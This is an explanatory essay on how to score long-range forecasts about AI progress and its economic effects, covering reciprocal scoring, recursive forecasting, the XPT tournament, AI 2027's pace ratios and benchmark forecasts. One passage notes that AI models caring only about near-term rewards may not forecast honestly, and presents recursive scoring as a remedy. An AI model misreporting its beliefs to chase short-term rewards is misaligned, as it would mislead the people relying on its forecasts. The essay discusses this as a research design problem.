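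The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it wrongly counts disagreement about which of the two is likelier as disagreement about economic effects. This doesn't seem to change the result much. The economists' median growth forecast for 2030 was only 0.6 percentage points higher in the moderate scenario than in the slow one. If their probabilities for the slow scenario have a standard deviation of about a third, the error would be about 2% of the total variance, leaving about 14% for disagreement about economic effects.

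Karger and colleagues also caution that respondents may have understood "rapid" differently, and that the survey may have missed people who expect the most extreme progress. But another panel survey, in February 2026, supports treating AI progress and its economic effects as separate questions. Its respondents gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, yet their economic forecasts were little different.

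### What link-by-link scoring adds

Suppose Ana and Ben each forecast three links:

- AI passes a demanding test of ability by 2030.
- If it does, most firms reorganise around it by 2035.
- If they do, a productivity boom follows by 2040.

Both think a boom can come only this way. AI then passes the test, but most firms don't reorganise and no boom comes. The table gives each forecaster's probability of the event and their log score (lower is better).

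| Question | What happened | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the test | Yes | 80%, scores 0.22 | 30%, scores 1.20 |
| Firms reorganise, if AI passes | No | 70%, scores 1.20 | 20%, scores 0.22 |
| Boom, if firms reorganise | Never tested | 60%, no score | 90%, no score |
| Total for the links | | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Boom by 2040, as a single question | No | 34%, scores 0.41 | 5%, scores 0.06 |

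A judge who asked only about the boom would rank Ben far ahead. Scoring the links separately shows that Ben was badly wrong about AI but right about firms, while Ana was right only about AI. The judge could also have scored their forecasts of AI ability in 2030, ten years before the boom question was settled.

With the log score, the scores for the links add up to the score for the whole chain of events. Ana gave a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to AI passing the test and firms not reorganising, so her score for the chain is −ln 0.24 = 1.43. Brier scores don't add up in this way.

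The survey by Karger and colleagues will allow a similar check in 2030, when a judge can compare its scenario probabilities with what AI can do and its growth forecasts with the official figures. The survey also covers AI use at work, which connects capability to growth. The median economist expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of US work hours in 2030, or 24.2% in the rapid scenario, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024.

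### What it misses

The links depend on each other, so a judge can't just multiply separate forecasts together. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that AI passes the test and a 50% chance that most firms reorganise. The chance of both is 25% if the two events are unrelated, but 50% if firms will reorganise if and only if AI passes the test. Forecasters therefore need to state the probability of each link given that the previous one has happened, as Ana and Ben did.

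Forecasts for different links can also succeed or fail together. A recession might slow AI investment, adoption and growth at once, and a forecaster who missed it would do badly on three questions because of one mistake. Likewise, three good scores may reflect a single lucky guess about the world economy.

Good scores on the early links also say little about the last one, which is where the economists mostly disagree.

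Some links never get a score. Ana and Ben disagreed about whether reorganisation would bring a boom, but firms didn't reorganise, so nobody learned who was right. The same will probably happen to the survey's most striking numbers, the forecasts of the economy under the rapid scenario, because the economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average.

A scoring rule stays proper if it leaves out forecasts whose condition is never met. Scoring only the cases with an extreme *outcome* rewards exaggeration, but here forecasters were told to assume the condition that decides whether they are scored. Their best strategy is still to state the true probability given that condition. However, they have little reason to think hard about a scenario that they expect never to happen.

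A judge can at least check whether the conditional forecasts fit the unconditional one. The economists' median forecasts for growth up to 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighted by the scenarios' average probabilities, these come to 2.5%, which matches their unconditional forecast. The check is rough, because medians need not average exactly. It is also a weak test of the rapid forecast, because raising that forecast from 3.3% to 5% would move the weighted average by only about 0.2 points.

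The three scenarios cover every possibility, so judges will eventually score one of each participant's three conditional forecasts. But Karger and colleagues asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario. If AI progress turns out slow or moderate, as the economists think likely, judges will have only a median to score for the scenario that happened. Survey designers who want to test conditional forecasts should ask for ranges in the most likely scenarios as well as the most dramatic one.

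## Can long-range forecasts be judged without waiting for the outcome?

A surrogate index needs data on similar cases whose outcomes are already known, and nobody has such data for AI's effect on the economy in 2050. Researchers have therefore tried to judge long-range forecasts by comparing them with other forecasts, or by looking at the forecasters' records on questions that settle sooner. Comparing forecasts can motivate people to work hard on a question that won't settle for decades, but it can't reveal a mistake that the whole group shares. Short-range records test forecasters against actual outcomes, but in the largest study so far they gave almost no guidance about whose long-range views to trust.

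### Paying forecasters to predict other forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions win larger prizes. The organiser can then award prizes within weeks, even for a question about pandemic deaths over the next century.

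If forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully, their best strategy is to do the same and report what they find. The method's weak point is that it depends on this expectation. In the researchers' example, three people each win a prize only if all three give the same figure for pandemic deaths. They could all say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they would win the same prize in each case. But if everyone knows that one of the three always does the serious work, and expects serious work to lead to a single answer, they can win only by all saying 500 million.

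Forecasters with private information have a reason to leave it out of their forecasts, because the other group may not know it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues suggest large teams whose members share what they learn. If each member of a 50-person team has a 10% chance of finding some obscure article, the chance that the whole team misses it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A larger team doesn't help when the private information is an unusual judgement, such as a specialist's sense of where AI is heading.

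Friends on opposite teams could also coordinate their answers, so organisers have to keep team membership secret. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes collusion in an experiment with a related method, where online workers earned money when their reports matched. They soon settled on false reports that paid better, and were less honest than workers on a flat fee. However, their task took no research, and rewards matter more when an honest answer takes work.

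### What the two studies found

To test whether reciprocal scoring reduces accuracy, Karger, Monrad and colleagues used questions that would settle soon. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people online to forecast the values of ten quantities on 30 June, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned these people to three groups with different prizes, and also recruited 17 superforecasters. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the control group's average (lower is better).

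| Group | Who won the prizes | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People drawn at random | −0.34 |
| Ordinary scoring | Those closest to the actual outcomes | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Those closest to the superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | Those closest to the actual outcomes | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring, and both did better than no incentive. On a second measure, which used all five percentiles people gave for each quantity, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61). But that measure added up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, so it rewarded people for giving five nearly identical numbers. The gap may only mean that the reciprocal group gave more honest ranges.

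Lehmann points out that the participants predicted a separate panel that they knew to be more skilled, so this was not really a test of two groups predicting each other. They may have treated the panel as a stand-in for the truth, and the panel earned its prizes by matching real outcomes. On a question about 2050, no panel would have that incentive, and the two groups would be predicting each other. The questions also settled within four weeks, so the study shows that the method can motivate people but provides little evidence about long-range accuracy.

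In the second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks in summer 2020 estimating how many Americans would die of Covid, first under existing policies and then under each of 13 hypothetical ones, such as a national mask mandate. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 (1 would mean identical rankings).

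Agreement between teams that read the same epidemiological models and news reports is weak evidence that either was right. Nobody can check the policy estimates directly, since the country did not run those experiments. The forecasts under existing policies could be checked, and they were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. That was near the forecasters' 75th percentile, so the miss was not extreme. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but deaths had passed 316,000 by the end of September.

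In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for scoring answers that nobody can verify and concluded that the evidence was still too limited to recommend them for use in science, policy or business.

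### Scoring today's forecast against the next one

Instead of using a second group, a judge can score this year's forecast against next year's, next year's against the one after, and the last against the outcome. Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposes this as a way to get honest long-range forecasts from AI models that care only about rewards that come soon. Human forecasters can have the same problem.

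The method relies on the fact that people who reason well can't expect their own forecasts to drift in a particular direction. Take a forecaster who gives a productivity boom by 2040 a 40% chance. She thinks next year's data is equally likely to be encouraging, which would raise her forecast to 60%, or discouraging, which would lower it to 20%. The average of 60% and 20% is 40%, her forecast today. If she expected her forecast to average 50% next year, she would already have good reason to raise it to 50% now.

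A forecaster's best prediction of her next forecast is also her best prediction of the outcome. Suppose she expects her next forecast to average 40%, and the judge penalizes her by the squared difference between that forecast and today's. If forecasting 40% today gives her an expected penalty of 0.04, forecasting 50% gives her 0.05. The same logic applies at every step up to the outcome.

A forecaster's probability can still fall steadily while a question stays open, even if the forecaster makes no error. Slow, the forecaster with a median of 20 years, starts at 50% for "within 20 years" and should say 41% after five quiet years. That fall was not certain in advance, because there was a 16% chance that the event would come in those five years and take the forecast to 100%. The average of the two possibilities, 0.84 × 41% + 0.16 × 100%, is 50%. A check for drift must therefore include the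 questions that have already settled as yes.

If a judge compares forecasters only with their own later forecasts, people who never change their minds can exploit the method. Someone who says 40% every year gets a perfect score until the final year, while a forecaster who learns from the data loses points for each revision. The judge should instead compare everyone with the same later forecast, made by someone who knows more.

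*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that pays forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Forecasters take turns, seeing all earlier forecasts, and after each turn there is a small chance that the market closes. The organiser then pays people according to how much they improved on the previous forecast, using the final forecast in place of the true outcome. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because the final forecaster knows little that they did not. The researchers prove that honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that all forecasters begin with the same beliefs and that their pieces of information are independent of one another, given the true outcome. The first assumption is doubtful for forecasts of AI's long-run effects, because people who disagree about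 those effects often disagree from the start. Srinivasan and colleagues had not yet tested the market with real people.

A bias that everyone shares can also build up along the chain. Arun shows that, with a squared-error score, the bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose ten forecasts are made a year apart, each by someone who adds 2 percentage points out of optimism. The last forecaster adds 2 points to an honest forecast, the one before aims at that inflated figure and adds 2 more, and the first ends up 20 points too high. Forecasts would then fall by 2 points a year on average, which a judge could notice. But if yearly changes typically varied by about 10 points, the judge would need around 100 unrelated questions for the drift to be twice its standard error.

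The chain of forecasts also has to end with a comparison to the true outcome. Arun calls this step essential, since without it a forecaster could score well by saying anything that later forecasters would repeat. For a 2050 question, a forecaster could collect 20 years of good scores before anyone learned whether the forecasts had been getting closer to the truth.

### Does accuracy fade with distance?

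The remaining option is to find people who forecast well over short periods and trust their long-range forecasts. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) listed as an open question whether people who are well calibrated on short- and mid-term forecasts are also well calibrated on long-term ones.

Long-range forecasts are hard to judge partly because so few have been good enough to score. Open Philanthropy found vague wording and missing probabilities in old forecasting exercises, most of which also had no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of the trend, to show whether the questions were hard. The forecasters also had little reason to be accurate, since even the best-known exercises seem never to have checked their own results. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites one set of 18 long-range predictions, of which assessors judged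 13 (72%) correct, but without a baseline we can't say whether that is impressive.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected better data from the 1980s onwards, using precise questions that looked 1 to 25 years ahead. When he published his results in 2005, only a few of the 10-year forecasts had come due, so his "long-term" group consisted mostly of forecasts 3 to 5 years ahead. According to Open Philanthropy, accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but by less than people often claim. Tetlock's later project, which identified the superforecasters, mostly used questions that resolved within six months.

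Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledge the limits of that later work in *False Dichotomy Alert*. The project's organisers chose questions that would settle soon and that experts thought had a 10% to 90% chance of a yes. On more than 400 such questions, the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and control groups. Nobody had tested the same methods on rare, extreme events, and the three expect the benefit of these methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

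Forecasting websites offer much more data, but only up to about ten years ahead. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, a site for hobbyists. Across all forecasts, there was almost no correlation between how far ahead a forecast was made and its Brier score (0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook). Questions that ran for longer had slightly better scores. But among forecasts on the same question, later ones were generally more accurate.

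These results are consistent because people ask different kinds of questions about next week and the next decade. Someone who says there is a 97% chance that Britain will still have a monarch in ten years will probably get a Brier score of 0.001. Someone who gives a 50% chance of rain next Tuesday will get 0.25, and might get 0.04 by waiting until Monday and saying 80%. The ten-year forecast scores better than either rain forecast only because the question was easier. Isolating the effect of distance therefore requires comparing forecasts on the same question, since different questions also vary in difficulty. The data also included only settled questions, so long-range questions that settled early are probably overrepresented.

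niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing. For the PredictionBook data the answer was 18 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another, and one method of averaging across questions gave more than 10²⁰ years. Such data can't tell us how much to trust a forecast about 2050.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most direct test so far began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, some of which would resolve within two years and others only in 2100. Participants also tried to persuade each other and could earn money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

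Experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the long run. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The gap was widest on AI. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that experts in the field gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.38%, with the caveat that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such a long period before.

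By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than the other group. The table shows the probabilities both groups had given to the actual outcomes.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
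| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four tests are much closer to one test, because the same unexpectedly fast progress lay behind all of them. If they were separate, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

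Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had forecast $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

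Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

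The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge the long-range forecasts. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Choosing the best short-range forecasters would therefore not have helped settle the disagreement between the 1% and 6% estimates.

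This doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasting, since nobody knows yet which long-range forecasts were good. The tournament's accuracy scores are also a noisy measure of skill. *AI Forecasting Evaluation*, a blog post about testing AI forecasters, cites a simulation in which a perfect forecaster beat one who was off by 12.5 points on average in about 92% of 100-question tournaments. This tournament had only 38 settled questions, many of them related, and its participants were much closer in skill than the two simulated forecasters. Luck in the scores also makes real correlations look weaker. If luck caused half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as about 0.28.

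### When the whole group is wrong

The results on AI also show that reciprocal scoring can reward a worse forecast. If a participant in 2022 had given AI's Olympiad gold a 25% chance, and had been scored by her squared distance from the superforecasters' 2.3%, her penalty would have been 0.05. She could have cut it to zero by saying 2.3% herself. Once AI reached the gold-medal standard, her Brier score would have been 0.56 for 25% and 0.95 for 2.3%, where lower is better.

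Researchers who study payment for agreement had already described the problem. In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Someone who knows this but is paid for matching others does best to say Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck propose asking people for both their own answer and the answer that less informed people would give, and paying more for deeper knowledge. Their method assumes that better-informed people can predict what the less informed will say, which is plausible for geography. But the experts and superforecasters in the tournament disagreed about whose knowledge was deeper.

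Karger, Monrad and colleagues anticipated the objection about bias and reply that organisers should choose reference forecasters with strong records, because nobody would then win by expecting those forecasters to be biased. But the superforecasters had such records and still gave 2.3%. A defender can point out that taking the median of the tournament participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so the group's view was a better target than most individuals' opinions, even though it was badly wrong about AI.

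Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that they mean reciprocal scores to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, and that even if the gains reach only one to five years ahead, the value in lives saved would be massive. This is a good argument for using reciprocal scoring to motivate people when a decision can't wait. But reciprocal scoring doesn't help a judge decide between two groups that disagree, because the choice of reference group determines which group scores better. For example, an expert who put the risk of extinction from AI at 3% would score badly against the superforecasters and well against the other experts.

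The tournament offered a bonus for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. By that measure the lower estimates look more credible, while short-range accuracy favoured neither side. But people whose views are near the middle of a group may simply find the group easier to predict.

### What the 2030 questions will add

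The next set of tournament questions settles in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. The results will show whether the people who did well on the 38 early questions also did well further out, and whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views of the risks by 2100 than other forecasters do. The questions cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services, global temperature and clean energy. Later the institute plans to compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. In the meantime, forecasts about AI capabilities that settle every few months, such as those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, can be scored sooner.

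Some of the 2030 results will be much more informative than others. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, since both groups thought a no was likely. The economic questions should distinguish better between forecasters, because the answers are quantities and a judge can measure how far off each forecast was.

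## How have forecasts about AI capabilities fared, and how were they scored?

Forecasts of AI capabilities can be checked much sooner than forecasts of AI's effects, and several groups have already checked theirs. Most of those forecasts from 2024 and 2025 were too cautious, especially about mathematics and coding. The main exception is *AI 2027*, a scenario whose events have mostly happened later than it predicted. The scoring method affects how bad a miss looks. Yes-or-no scoring can pass a forecast whose event came years early and fail one that missed by a few months.

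### A survey that settled within a year

The AI Digest survey of 421 people covered FrontierMath and four other benchmarks. Epoch AI compared the forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey closed | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
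| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Many respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish strong hacking results. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores partly because they expected companies to train for the benchmark, and because benchmark scores often approach the maximum quickly once they start climbing.

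According to *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025), the survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During that time, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. Someone who answered in January had a much easier question than someone who answered in early December, so a judge who ranks individuals should compare only people who answered on the same side of the announcement.

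Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But three ratings by one company are too few to show that the respondents were poor judges of risk.

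The half of respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected this later. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had likewise found no link between short-range accuracy and long-range views. Epoch AI suggests that one reason is that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades, differ in this way.

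### How the pace ratio works

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might develop until the end of 2027. In their story, AI takes over the coding work at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far better than people at almost everything, by the end of the year. They included many figures for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. When they graded the first year, they reported how fast reality was moving compared with the story as a *pace ratio*.

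OpenAI's market value shows how the calculation works:

1. Take the starting point. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025.
2. Find how long the scenario allowed for the milestone. Its leading company was worth $500 billion by June, two months later.
3. Find how long reality took. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, six months later.
4. Divide the first time by the second. The pace ratio is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

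If a predicted milestone has not been reached, a judge can calculate how much of the predicted progress has occurred. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. That is 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, a ratio of about 0.19.

A ratio of 1 means the forecast got the speed right. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally large misses in opposite directions.

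AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall ratio at about 0.65. The group sorted 15 numerical predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave 0.58 to 0.66 depending on the type of average. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, but seven of them were about computing power, which the group considered less central to AI progress than what the systems could do.

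Dividing the scenario's time spans by the ratio also gives new dates. The start of 2027 is 21 months after April 2025, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, so events the scenario places there would come in December 2027. The scenario places superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after April 2025. At the slower pace, it would take about 51 months and come in mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

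In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and found that progress was 0.7 to 0.9 times as fast as predicted, with 0.75 as its working figure. At that speed, AI would take over coding in mid-2027.

Three months later this estimate already looked too slow. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this to calculate that AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times, a speed-up that came five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. That forecast has a Brier score of more than 0.92, although the outcome is itself an estimate, and METR would not have been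 surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

A pace ratio is based on past progress, so it makes a poor forecast when progress is accelerating. Someone who stretched the whole scenario's timeline by the February 2026 ratio would have missed the speed-up later that year.

### The same forecasts under a yes-or-no test

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, checked his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd (2026) reports that in August 2025 he expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 32% by the end of 2026. It was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI therefore made the progress he had expected to take 16 months in at most 4, a pace ratio of at least 4.

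The table compares that forecast with three from *AI 2027*. A simple calculation from the published figures gives the ratios.

| Forecast | What happened | Yes-or-no verdict | Pace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | Reached in October | Wrong | 0.33 |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Wrong | 0.19 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue of $18 billion by late 2025 | About $20 billion | Right | 1.1 |
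| Todd: at least 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September | Right | At least 4 |

(Revenue grows by multiplication, so its ratio compares logarithms. OpenAI's revenue started from about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024.)

Todd's forecast was wrong about the speed by a factor of at least 4, yet it passes the yes-or-no test, which checks only whether AI reached the predicted level in time. The valuation forecast fails the same test because OpenAI reached $500 billion four months late, and it would have failed in the same way if OpenAI had never reached it. A yes-or-no verdict on the scenario's coding milestone will have the same flaw if AI takes over coding in December 2027 instead of January. Some scorecards give no verdict before the date. For example, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marks such claims "open".

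The pace ratio ignores how confident the forecaster was, so a writer who was 90% confident in a scenario gets the same ratio as one who was 20% confident. It is not a proper scoring rule, so a judge who also wants to test confidence needs probabilities by date and one of the scoring rules that work while outcomes are still open.

### Why 2% to 4% can be as large a step as 10% to 20%

Todd thinks he went wrong partly because he counted percentage points. A benchmark usually mixes easy and hard problems, so when AI improves steadily, its score tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. A gain of two percentage points therefore represents more progress at either end of the scale than in the middle.

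The *odds* of solving a problem are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 2% chance of success gives odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.020, and a 4% chance gives odds of about 0.042, roughly double.

| Change in score | Gain in points | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 2.0 |

If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, a forecaster who expects the same gain in percentage points will predict 6% the next year, while one who expects the same proportional gain will predict 8%, then about 15% the year after.

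The choice of scale can change whether progress appears to match a forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score to rise from 2% to 20% in a year, and after six months it is 6%. The score has risen 4 of the expected 18 points, or 22% of the gain in half the time, which gives a pace ratio of 0.44. But a score growing tenfold in a year at a steady rate would be at 6.3% after six months, so by that measure progress is almost exactly on pace. For SWE-bench Verified, where scores were already high, using odds instead of points only lowers the ratio from 0.19 to 0.16.

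The choice of scale can also change which forecaster wins. If the score turns out to be 10%, a forecaster who said 2% is off by 8 percentage points and one who said 20% is off by 10. In odds, the second forecaster is closer, off by a factor of 2.3 compared with 5.4 for the first. Neither scale gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, because the median of a forecaster's beliefs stays the median on both. But since the ranking can differ, the judge should choose the scale before the result is known.

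### The expert panel

The largest set of dated forecasts comes from a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asks 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the survey.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 55% by 2027, 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
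| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by 2030 | At least 33% soon after 20 December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people take | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

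The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the FrontierMath forecasts, and Todd gives the last two rows. The coding forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the score the experts had forecast for 2030.

That result is less certain than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five added only two to the total solved by any model. The median expert's forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. With so few problems, a score of 33% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. But Todd puts the best score by the end of 2025 at 53%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the forecast and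 the result.

Some experts were less cautious than others. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the same benchmark by 2030. The institute wants to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like this one and see what they believe about other topics.

The panel's forecasts also look cautious next to the AI Digest survey, whose respondents predicted in the winter of 2024–25 that AI would reach 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Todd, who thought of himself as more bullish than most of the panel, expected 32% by the end of 2026. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was reasonable, but once the faster trend held, his errors all went in one direction.

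### Mathematics, a long-range forecast overtaken early

In mathematics, AI has already reached a milestone that most forecasters thought was many years away.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. It asked when AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. Todd reports that the median in a similar survey in December 2024 was about 2054, so the date had moved later after a year of rapid progress in AI.

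In May 2026 an AI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, an old conjecture about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a mathematician wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) reports a test called First Proof, in which AI systems produced a passing solution to seven of ten new research problems. Then on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the motion of fluids. Up to 10,000 AI agents had worked on it, according to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

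Scoring the researchers' forecast requires a probability for September 2026, but only a median is available. If we read the 2054 median as a constant yearly chance, the researchers gave a solution by that date a probability of about 4%. A forecaster with a median of mid-2030 would have given it about 20%, so the result favours that forecaster by about 5 to 1. Other assumptions about how the yearly chance changes would give other figures. Grace and colleagues also found that the wording of the question greatly affects the answers. People asked for the year of a 50% chance of human-level AI gave an average of 17 years, while those asked for probabilities in fixed years gave 34. Even if the same effect had doubled the wait for a Millennium problem, the corrected median would still be about 2039.

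Other forecasters gave probabilities for similar events, and the differences between their questions matter for the scores:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI could solve a problem of this kind | 50% by about 2054 |
| Panel experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or helps substantially | 60% by 2040 |
| Todd | AI solves one | 7% by December 2027 |
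| Metaculus users, June 2026 | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it | 50% by December 2035 |

Todd's 7% has a Brier score of 0.86. The panel's 60% has a better score, 0.16, but only because the question had a distant deadline. If the experts thought the chance was the same every year, they gave about 6% to the first year, which is when the event happened. To measure how well they understood the speed of AI progress, a judge should have asked them for probabilities by several dates.

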